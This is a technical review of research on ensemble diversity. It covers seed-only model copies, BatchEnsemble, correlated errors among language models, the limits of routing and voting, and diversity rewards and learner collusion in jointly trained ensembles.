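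When Cakiroglu and colleagues collected 64 answers per copy to each problem, the gap at the 10% threshold fell from 11.3 to 5.8 points, and chance accounted for 4.7 of those. At that sample size, the test would detect a true 5-point gap about 90% of the time but would still miss most 2-point gaps. They also tried 361 more geometry problems, a second dataset, and five copies of a three-billion-parameter model. None of these oracle gaps was significantly larger than chance would produce. The seed alone therefore seems unlikely to produce large strengths in these models, though it could still produce small ones.

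### Attempts to use the differences

Cakiroglu and colleagues found no way to benefit from whatever strengths the copies had. They tried five kinds of router, three that read the text of the problem and two that also used the image. At the 10% threshold, the best router scored 1.7 points higher than the best copy (95% interval −3.3 to +3.8). It chose wrongly on 41% of the problems where the choice mattered, below the break-even rate of 48%, but the test was too small to rule out luck. In the later experiments, none of 63 router comparisons showed a clear gain.

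Picking a copy at random for each answer did no better than using the copy that scored highest on a separate set of problems. Averaging the five copies' weights into one model also gave no detectable improvement.

Voting could help even without specialists, since it can cancel unrelated errors. But several answers from one copy can also be put to a vote, so the fair comparison is between that vote and one pooled across copies. With nine answers per geometry problem, the vote pooled from all five copies beat the best copy's own vote by 1.1 points (interval −1.3 to +3.5). On the second dataset, MathVista, a collection of visual mathematics problems, the pooled vote was 1.5 points worse.

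The routers could exploit specialisation when it was predictable. As a check, Cakiroglu and colleagues created artificial specialists by moving correct answers from one copy to another, according to a feature of the problem that a router could detect. A router then gained 7.9 points out of a possible 14.6. By contrast, *The Routing Plateau* reports that in pools of entirely different language models, much of the oracle gap remains after repeated sampling.

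### Copies that share weights or earlier training

The five copies may have been so alike partly because they all started from the same trained model. Reinforcement learning changed only a small set of added weights. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to settle in the same low-loss region, which limits how much they can differ.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, had several small language models share the first part of their training, then trained each one separately with the data in a different order. The later the models separated, the less their predictions differed, and this decline followed a power law.

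Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights can still differ in useful ways. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), which tested models on several kinds of real-world shift, found no benefit from ensembles of fine-tuned large transformers. But ensembles of convolutional networks, an older design for images, were more accurate under shift than methods that explore only one valley of the loss landscape, even when all members started from the same pretrained weights. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a large image model from one pretrained version. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 1.9 points on images with changed contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

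BatchEnsemble goes further and has the members share most of their weights at all times. It is popular because it promises the benefits of an ensemble for little more than the cost of one network. Each layer has one shared table of weights, W. Member i also has two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ, which rescale the rows and columns of the table:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ),

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four members need only 1.6% more weights than a single network, while four separate networks need 300% more.

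Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble members barely differ. Their disagreement on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for separately trained networks. Accuracy on these images was 54.7% for BatchEnsemble, 55.8% for a single network and 57.5% for a deep ensemble. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the members had almost identical weights and gave almost identical labels, even on unfamiliar images.

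The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results than Zamyatin and colleagues did, and they attribute most of the difference to its larger networks and longer training. They have not tested how diverse the members are at that scale, so their result is best supported for small networks with short training.

### Members trained on different data

Different training data gives members a more obvious reason to specialise. Cakiroglu and colleagues also trained one copy on geometry problems and another on MathVista, then tested both on 424 problems from the two sources. They did this with a light version of the training, which was the same as in the seed experiment, and a stronger version, which ran for three times as many steps, used more problems and changed more of the model's weights. The table shows how often each copy answered correctly.

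| Training | Trained on | Geometry problems | MathVista problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Geometry | 37.7% | 62.8% |
| Light | MathVista | 34.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger | Geometry | 45.2% | 64.4% |
| Stronger | MathVista | 38.8% | 67.8% |

After light training, the copy trained on geometry was better on both kinds of problem, so there was no reason to send any problems to the other copy. At the 10% threshold, the oracle gap was 4.5 points, compared with averages of 4.1 and 3.8 under the two versions of the chance test, so there was no detectable specialisation that an oracle could use to improve coverage. The copies were still more diverse than chance explains. Only one of the two reached the threshold on 12.0% of problems, significantly more than the 9.5% expected by chance.

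After stronger training, each copy improved on the original model by 7 to 10 points on its own kind of problem and by about 3.5 points on the other kind. The oracle gap at the 10% threshold was now 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 and 2.8 from chance, and none of the 2,000 random deals produced a gap that large. Because the stronger training changed three things at once, the experiment can't show which of them created the specialists.

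At the 10% threshold, routing each problem to the copy trained on that kind of problem lowered coverage by 0.9 points, because the geometry copy reached the threshold on 83.2% of MathVista problems and the MathVista copy on only 81.0%. At a 70% threshold, the MathVista copy did better on these problems, with 62.5% against 58.2% for the geometry copy. The same routing then covered eight more of the 424 problems than the best single copy, a gain of 1.9 points with an interval from 0 to 4.0.

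With two copies of each kind, a router that looked up similar problems gained 3.8 points at the 70% threshold (interval 0.5 to 6.8). This was the only clear gain among 36 comparisons, and Cakiroglu and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The MathVista copy's advantage seems to be mostly that it reliably solves problems the other copy could already solve sometimes. Such a specialist would add little to an application that can check many attempts, but might help more when only one attempt is possible.

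Image models offer a clearer case of specialisation. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 of them, mostly in pairs with one ordinary ResNet-50. For most comparisons, they used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that no model was simply better. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model classified correctly. The count was lowest for models that differed only in their random seed. It was higher for models with different training settings, higher still for different architectures and then different training objectives, and highest for models trained on different large datasets.

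When two models differed only in their random seed, neither tended to be much more confident than the other on the images that it alone got right. Models with different architectures did show this tendency, but the differences lined up with recognisable classes only when the training datasets differed. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, did better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on images of nature.

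Combining the models in an ensemble could make use of their different strengths. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images and ALIGN, another model trained on web images and captions, on 75.5%. Combining their predictions gave 83.4%. This needed no separate router, because the more confident model's prediction usually determines the combined result. The method works only if each model is more confident where it is right, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first had to adjust the models' confidence levels to make them comparable. Both models also have to run on every image, whereas Cakiroglu and colleagues' routers had to select a copy before either had made a prediction.

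The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the pairs with the fewest shared errors tended to differ in both data and objective. CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with captions, while ResNet-50 learned to predict labels. The experiment does show that models with nearly equal overall accuracy can have different strengths that nobody planned.

### Whether a larger single model does as well

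Even if members differ usefully, an ensemble uses more computation than one of its members, and a designer could use that extra computation for a bigger network instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether ensembles are more robust than a single network of the same accuracy. Others had found that when image classifiers' accuracy on shifted images is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary images, the points lie close to a line. Abe and colleagues relied on this pattern, under which a method provides extra robustness only if it lifts a model above that line.

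Abe and colleagues used over 200 existing image classifiers to fit lines relating accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy on shifted ones. They also trained ensembles of four networks that differed only in their random seed. The ensembles were more accurate than their members on both kinds of image, but the lines for ensembles and single models were almost identical. Ensembles that mixed different architectures of similar accuracy were also no more accurate under shift than the line predicted. If an ensemble raises ordinary accuracy from 90% to 92%, its accuracy under shift should therefore be about that of a single network with 92% ordinary accuracy.

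Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that had equal error scores, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newer set of similar photographs. They measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image, and found that the improvements fell largely on the same images. The correlation was 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as between two ensembles. If the members' separate strengths had given the ensemble something a wider network lacks, the two should have improved on different images.

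They also offer a different explanation for the growing disagreement that Fort and colleagues saw on unfamiliar images. Members disagree more about images that a typical member is unsure about, whether those images are ordinary or shifted, and shifted sets contain more such images.

These results are limited to averages over whole test sets, so they do not show whether a larger network would match an ensemble on the worst group. The mixed ensembles were also limited to standard ImageNet models and did not include pairs with very different training, such as ResNet-50 and ALIGN. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a dependable way to improve a model, and acknowledge that training one network to match them is not always easy.

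*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives theoretical support for these earlier findings in random-feature models, which are simplified neural networks where training adjusts only the last layer. When each member has more adjustable weights than there are training examples, an infinitely large ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model.

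The case for ensembles is stronger in work on language models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a model's avoidable error into a part that averaging with other copies removes and a part that remains. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the removable part shrinks more slowly. In one family of models with independent seeds, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the removable part by about 31% and the remaining part by about 42%. Averaging therefore removes a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models, and they conclude that ensembles become more competitive with a single larger model as size increases.

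The strongest counterexample so far comes from training with limited data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on computation. They carefully tuned single models of four sizes and extrapolated that an infinitely large one would reach a loss of 3.43 (lower is better). Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seed approached a loss of 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to beat 3.43. When the members were tuned for the ensemble's performance rather than their own, the limit fell to 3.27.

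A single network can still represent much of what the ensemble has learned. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Ordinary training on the same data doesn't find that solution. Kim and colleagues' loss figures are for text from the same source as the training data, so they don't test Abe and colleagues' finding about distribution shift.

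Kim and colleagues explain the advantage using a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Many inputs contain several features that are each enough to identify them. A car, for example, can be identified by its wheels, windows or headlights. A single network tends to learn only one such feature, and copies with different seeds learn different ones by chance. Averaging then combines more features than any single copy uses. If this theory is right, the copies should perform equally well on ordinary photographs, where all the features are visible, and differ most where some are missing. That would fit the differences D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images.

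## Whether different language models fail on different questions

Language model copies that differed only in their random seed had no detectable strengths of their own, but image models trained on very different data did specialise. Language models from different developers could resemble either case. The developers choose data, architecture and training separately, so they use different methods in Littlewood and Miller's terms, and the covariance between their models' failures could even be negative. But those methods may be very similar in practice. If the models do fail on different questions, a system can benefit by routing each question to one model, letting several vote, or having a model merge their answers.

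### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It counts only these questions because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. The data are 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from HuggingFace's public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 from Stanford's public leaderboard, Helm.

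Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, random choices would agree 12.7% of the time, and the average pair agreed 42.3%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choices do, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

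Shared origins explain part of the agreement between models. On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for shared origins. The regression for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

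This measure is most relevant to voting, where a shared wrong answer can win. A router fails when all the models are wrong on the same question, even if their answers differ. The measure does not include how often that happens.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that reflects both problems:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

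Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 80%. Independent models would agree on the right answer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and on a wrong one 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If observed agreement is 74%, κ is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.25, compared with 0 for independent models.

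Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. On two sets of difficult questions, κ was higher for more accurate models. A positive κ is unsurprising, because the chance baseline treats all questions as equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that unequal difficulty alone makes failures coincide. But κ was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain why κ rises with accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key might partly explain it, since good models would tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

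Two models can fail together less often even as their errors become more alike. If each fails independently on 30% of questions, they fail together on 9%. If they improve until each fails on 10%, and half of those failures are shared, they fail together on only 5%. But the second model is less useful than before, because it correctly answers half of the questions the first one fails, instead of 70%.

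### The limit set by shared failures

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculates how much a pool could gain. Let β be the share of questions on which every model is wrong. A system that returns one of the models' answers must fail on all of these, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Its largest possible gain over the best single model is

share of questions the best model gets wrong − β.

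If the best model fails on 20 of 100 questions, and on 12 of those every other model fails too, a perfect router gains 8 points over the best model. Voting can't gain more than that either, but a model that merges the answers into a new one could, because the new answer could be right when all the originals are wrong.

The ceiling is the oracle's score, and Chen acknowledges that the idea is old. Chen criticises the habit of judging a pool by the average correlation between pairs of models' errors. The table shows why this average can mislead, using two hypothetical pools and four questions.

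| Model | Questions it gets wrong in pool 1 | Questions it gets wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 |

In both pools, each model fails on half the questions and each pair of models fails together on exactly one. But all three models in pool 1 fail on question 1, so that pool's ceiling is 75%, while the ceiling for pool 2 is 100%. Comparing models in pairs doesn't reveal this difference. The covariance formula for two software versions has the same limitation, because it covers only two versions at a time.

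Chen measured β on pools drawn from 67 models by 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Questions | Models | Best model | Oracle | Questions every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science, multiple choice) | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

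On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 2.1% of questions. They did so on 5.2%, about 2.5 times as often (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). The prediction was accurate for pairs of language models but became steadily worse as Chen enlarged the pool.

Chen attributes this to questions that every model gets wrong. If all models fail on the same 5% of questions and each fails independently on 20% of the rest, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and five models all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models barely lowers this rate, because it cannot fall below 5%.

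The result for GPQA-Diamond looks much better, but the questions are multiple choice. With 52 models and four options, at least one model will nearly always be right, even by guessing. Chen therefore asked the same questions without the options and had five language models grade the answers. There were then 10 questions out of 79 (12.7%) that no model answered correctly. The best model's accuracy also fell, from 91% to 77%, so the possible gain stayed at roughly 10 points.

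### Strengths and lucky answers

The oracle's lead also includes luck, which accounted for most of the gap among Cakiroglu and colleagues' five copies of one model. Teng-Ruei Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, separates luck from repeatable strengths in pools of different models. Routing benchmarks often record one answer from each model and give the oracle credit if any is right. If ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a question, at least one succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but a router succeeds only 10% of the time, whichever model it picks.

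For each question, let p* be the success probability of the model most likely to solve it. The gap between a router and the recorded oracle is then the average over questions of

(p* − the chosen model's success probability) + (the recorded oracle's success probability − p*).

A better router could close the first part. The second part is luck, which no router that picks one model per question can capture.

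Suppose models A and B face three equally common kinds of question. Each model has an independent 50% chance of solving the first kind. A always solves the second kind and B never does, and the reverse is true for the third. A alone scores 50%. A perfect router, which sends each question to the model more likely to solve it, scores (50 + 100 + 100)/3 = 83.3%. The recorded oracle, which counts a question as solved if either model got it right, scores (75 + 100 + 100)/3 = 91.7%, because at least one model solves the first kind 75% of the time. Of the 41.7 points between A and the recorded oracle, 33.3 come from repeatable strengths and 8.3 from luck.

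To measure the split, Chen had 11 open models answer each question 30 times, using 500 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best model | Perfect router | Recorded oracle | Luck's share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.0% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 12% |
| MATH-500 | 77.3% | 83.7% | 87.3% | 36% |

So most of the gap was repeatable. *The Routing Plateau* supports this with a larger test, in which nine models answered each of 5,000 questions ten times. The oracle's score was about the same whether models were judged on single answers or had to get most of their answers to a question right.

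Even when a model reliably does better than others on certain questions, it may be impossible to predict this from the question. In a revision of the paper, Teng-Ruei Chen built a router that found similar past questions and chose the model that had done best on them. On 100 MATH-500 questions not used in its training, the router scored 79.7%, compared with 80.0% for always using the model that had done best on the training questions and 85.0% for a perfect router.

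Some repeatable strengths may not reflect ability. On multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond questions, the best of the 11 models scored 50.4% and a perfect router would score 82.7%. But a model that can't solve a question may still give the same answer every time. If 11 models each settled on one of four options at random, at least one would be right on 96% of questions. These lucky guesses would look like strengths under repeated sampling, but a router couldn't predict from the question which model had guessed correctly.

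The gap also depends on which models are in the pool. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) applied the same method to current reasoning models and estimated that a perfect router would beat the best single model by only 1.27 points.

### What routers achieve

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten routing methods on 33 models and 21 datasets. One part used 20 models with about seven billion parameters each. Different models led in mathematics, coding and other areas, so a router could use these differences. According to Teng-Ruei Chen, the best routers averaged 71% to 72%, while the oracle averaged 91.6%.

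The leading routers all scored about the same, and close to a simple rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the highest accuracy on that dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of routing comes from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code, rather than from judging individual questions. Avengers, one of the leading routers, mainly groups similar questions and needs no neural-network training.

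The other part of the benchmark used 13 leading models of the time, which varied widely in price and ability. The best router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, and a router could match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost. Several other routers failed to beat GPT-5. A commercial router from OpenRouter, which used its own pool of models, scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5.

Josef Chen found even less benefit with 15 models on a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, where the oracle beat the best model by only 4.4 points. A simple router scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best model, a difference that chance could explain. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, and it picked the best overall model every time.

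These results are compatible. Li and colleagues' small models had similar overall ability, but different models did best in different subjects, and a router can recognise the subject from the question. In Chen's pool, the best model was right on most questions, and the wording of the others gave little indication of which other model would answer them correctly.

### Whether diversity predicts voting gains

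Voting needs no router, but two weaker models can outvote the best one. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an exact formula for the gain from a vote among three models:

gain over the best model = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

B is the best model's accuracy. D is the share of questions on which both models in a pair fail, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share on which all three fail. The vote fails when at least two models fail. The sum of the three pairs' shares, 3D, counts a question once if exactly two models fail and three times if all three fail, so the vote's failure rate is 3D − 2F.

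Suppose three models each fail on 20% of questions, and all three fail together on 5%. If pairs of models fail together on 8% of questions on average, a majority vote fails on 3 × 8% − 2 × 5% = 14%, which is 6 points better than a single model. If that average is 12%, the vote fails on 26%, which is 6 points worse.

Kim tried every group of three in three pools of models.

| Benchmark | Models | Groups of three | Groups where the vote beat the best model | Average change in accuracy |
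|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions about documents) | 20 | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In every group, the best model got at least one question wrong that another model got right. But the other two outvoted a correct best model 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one. The comparison is slightly biased against voting, because Kim identified the best model using the same questions. Picking it on half the questions and testing on the other half raised the success rates to about 16%, 13% and 3%.

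Designers often choose which models to combine using diversity measures such as disagreement, the share of questions that exactly one model in a pair gets right. In Kim's data, groups with more disagreement gained less from voting, with correlations of −0.69 on MMLU-Pro, −0.62 on TruthfulQA and −0.59 on MuSiQue. However, weaker models disagreed more, which confounds the comparison. When Kim held the best and average accuracy fixed, the correlations became +0.29, +0.25 and −0.13, respectively. Only the MMLU-Pro correlation was clearly different from zero.

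The rate at which pairs fail together, D, was a better predictor. With the same two accuracies fixed, its correlations with the gain were −0.40, −0.52 and −0.18, partly because a higher D directly reduces the gain in the formula. When Kim fixed the accuracy of all three members, the correlations shrank to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07, and the TruthfulQA result depended on how Kim handled unreadable answers. On questions not used for fitting, none of the five diversity measures added much to a prediction based on the three accuracies alone.

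So diversity has some value for choosing between groups of similar ability, but it says much less than the members' accuracies do.

### Mixing models or resampling one

As with votes among copies of one model, a fair test compares a mixture with several answers from the best model.

Early results for mixing models didn't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of generating and merging many answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers, where each model sees all the answers from the previous layer and writes a new one. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of response quality, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni.

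*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) separated these explanations by merging several answers from one strong model. This method beat mixing different models on many benchmarks, particularly when the models varied in quality. The paper also identified some situations where mixing could help.

The strongest evidence for mixing language models comes from Josef Chen, who matched the models' quality more closely. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared a combination of different models with repeated answers from the best one. With three answers each, the mixed combination was more accurate in all 60 random splits of the recorded answers, by between 1 and 5 points and by 2.7 on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one. On MATH-500, where the correlation between different models' errors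 was 0.59, the advantage fell to 2 points and could have been due to chance.

If a program can check the answers, resampling helps with questions that a model solves only some of the time. Further attempts are useless if the model always fails, but a different model may succeed.

Teng-Ruei Chen proves that, with such a checker and independent answers, repeatedly asking the model most likely to solve a question is at least as good as asking every model once. On MATH-500, 11 attempts by that model would solve 94.6% of questions, while one attempt by each of the 11 models would solve 87.4%. But this requires knowing the best model for each question in advance. Without that knowledge, asking several models protects against choosing one that consistently fails.

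Many tasks have no reliable checker, so another language model has to judge or merge the answers, and it may make the same mistakes as the models that produced them. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

### The hardest and least familiar questions

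The router and voting scores above are averages over benchmark questions, so they could hide poor results on the hardest ones. Li and colleagues looked separately at the 410 test questions (11.9% of the total) that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Avengers got 24.6% of these right, and EmbedLLM, another leading router, got 23.2%. Picking a model at random would get at most 15%, so the routers had some ability to find the right specialist, but they usually failed to do so.

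Luck probably makes routers look worse at finding specialists than they are, because some of the specialists they seem to miss may have been right only once, by chance. On the MATH-500 questions that at most three of Teng-Ruei Chen's 11 models got right, luck accounted for 43% of the gap between the best model and the recorded oracle.

Josef Chen's β also measures reliability on hard questions, since it counts the questions that every model gets wrong, where choosing a different model cannot help. On a set of competition problems harder than MATH-500, all 67 models failed on 13 of 298 questions, or 4.4%. The rate on MATH-500 was about the same, so harder problems did not clearly produce more shared failures.

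Donghwan Kim's voting results are less informative about hard questions because the main analysis kept only questions for which every model gave a readable answer. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher on these questions than on the excluded ones.

There is less evidence about distribution shift. *LLMRouterBench* trained and tested its routers on different questions from the same datasets. Their success depended largely on recognising subjects they had already seen, so they could do much worse on a new one. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* recommends rechecking both the pool and the router whenever the subject area changes, because the models' relative strengths and the router's ability to recognise them may both change.

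## Rewarding members for disagreeing

Separately trained members differ only as much as their seeds, data and designs make them. Engineers can create more differences by training the members together and rewarding them for giving different outputs. Some versions are designed to make an ensemble harder to attack, but most are designed to reduce how often members fail together on ordinary or shifted inputs. The results depend heavily on which inputs the reward covers.

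### A loss that rewards difference

A diversity reward changes the quantity that training minimises to

loss = average member loss − β × diversity,

where β sets the strength of the reward. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, define diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss. For squared error, this is the spread in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. Substituting the definition gives

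loss = (1 − β) × average member loss + β × ensemble loss.

When β is 0, each member trains independently. When β is 1, called joint training, only the ensemble's combined output matters. Jeffares and colleagues prove that when β is above 1, the members can lower the loss without limit by making their predictions differ more.

An early version is negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao described in 1999. It adds a penalty to member i's loss when its output lies on the same side of the ensemble's average f̄ as the other members' outputs do:

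penalty = (fᵢ − f̄) × Σ(fⱼ − f̄), summed over the other members j.

The deviations from an average add up to zero, so the other members' deviations sum to −(fᵢ − f̄), and the penalty is −(fᵢ − f̄)². Penalising correlation is therefore the same as rewarding spread, apart from a scaling factor in the weight.

The reward can push a correct member towards a wrong answer. Suppose the right output for a training input is 10, member A gives 10, and member B gives 6 and can't improve. A's best output is 10 when β is 0, about 11.3 when β is 0.5, and 14 when β is 1. The average of 14 and 6 is right, but A is now as wrong as B, so a router that sent this input to A would get a wrong answer. The average would also be wrong on a similar new input if A still gave 14 and B gave the right answer.

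### Why small networks gain and large ones lose

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 classifier ensembles, most with four members. They used each of four diversity measures both as a reward and as a penalty. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18. The table compares the accuracy of these ensembles with that of ordinary ones, counting a difference as better or worse only if it exceeds two standard errors.

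| Training | Networks | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for diversity | Small | 66 | 7 | 12 |
| Reward for diversity | Large | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Penalty for diversity | Small | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Penalty for diversity | Large | 37 | 78 | 40 |

The counts cover a range of reward strengths, so they don't show how often a carefully tuned reward would help, but the reversal between small and large networks is clear. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy without a reward, 71.1% with β at 0.5 and 70.2% with β at 0.9. The rewards did not improve robustness to a mild shift either. Abe and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 ensembles on a newer set of similar photographs and saw the same pattern as on the original test images.

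Their explanation starts from predictions that are already right. If two classifiers both give the correct label a probability of 98%, they have almost no room to differ by becoming more confident, so one of them has to become less confident. If its probability drops to 60%, the ensemble's falls to 79%, and if it drops to 1%, the ensemble may choose the wrong label.

Large networks are in this position on many inputs. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with at least 90% confidence, and about 95% of those were correct. Small networks are uncertain or wrong more often, and in those cases a different answer from another member can help.

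Rewarding disagreement would do no harm if it created disagreement only on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Abe and colleagues checked this by finding the test images with the most disagreement after rewarded training, then looking at how an ordinary ensemble classified them. The ordinary ensemble got most of them right, with both small and large networks, so the reward did not limit disagreement to the ensemble's errors.

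If this explanation is correct, large networks should benefit from a diversity reward when their outputs have no upper limit, because one member's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues found some support for this when they trained large networks with squared error instead of the usual classification loss. Of 16 ensembles trained with a diversity reward, 12 did better than the ordinary ensemble.

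Choosing existing models for their diversity can also weaken an ensemble, even though it leaves the models themselves unchanged. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from networks with different designs. When average member quality was equal, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of one design. But the best ensembles mostly consisted of the best individual networks, which gave very similar predictions. The same was true on ImageNet photographs corrupted with effects such as blur and noise.

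Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, showed the opposite pattern, and the most diverse forest performed best. The belief that more diversity is better comes largely from work on ensembles of simple models like these trees.

### When members' errors cancel only in training

Jeffares and colleagues compared joint training, with β at 1, with separate training for eight kinds of network on ImageNet. Joint training did worse for all eight, even though it directly minimises the loss that matters in use. Five ResNet-18 networks together reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly. For SqueezeNet, a much smaller design, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 42.7%.

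Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to "learner collusion", in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average, as when A gives 14 and B gives 6. This increases measured diversity even though neither member has learned anything the other hasn't.

They tested the explanation on four datasets where the networks predicted numbers from tables. As β approached 1, the spread between members grew sharply and often far exceeded the ensemble's own squared error. Much of this spread was a fixed offset, with some members always predicting too high and others always too low. Subtracting each member's average offset left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but typically removed about half the spread.

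The members had also become dependent on one another. Removing a random subset raised the error sharply when β was close to 1, but had little effect at lower values. In separate experiments on the CIFAR photographs, joint training widened the gap between training and test loss, so the cancellation on the training images did not carry over fully to new ones.

Collusion mostly appeared close to full joint training, so milder rewards could largely avoid it. The ImageNet results from the two groups are consistent with this. With the reward, Abe and colleagues' ResNet-18 ensembles lost 1.3 points at β = 0.9, while Jeffares and colleagues' ensembles lost 5.4 points at β = 1, although the two groups used different training settings and ensemble sizes.

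Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) dispute the collusion explanation in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. They trained a network to identify speech sounds from brain recordings, which are so noisy that the network has to combine many recordings of the same sound. With 100 recordings per decision, training on the averaged output gave a balanced accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 11.3% for training on single recordings and averaging the predictions afterwards. They argue that training on the averaged output is structurally similar to training an ensemble jointly, and that it succeeded where collusion should have made it fail.

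The similarity is limited, though, because Özdogan and colleagues used a single network with the same weights for every recording. That network can't add a fixed amount to one member's output and subtract it from another's, so the simplest kind of collusion is impossible. Their result shows that training on an average can work well, but it is weak evidence about separate networks. The advantage also reversed on a task where a person imagined saying digits.

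Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, say it is still debated whether large networks benefit from diversity rewards. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ensembles of language models with three versions of negative correlation learning, and none differed significantly from an ordinary ensemble on shifted text. Rewarding differences between the models' internal representations did not help on text either, although it had helped with images.

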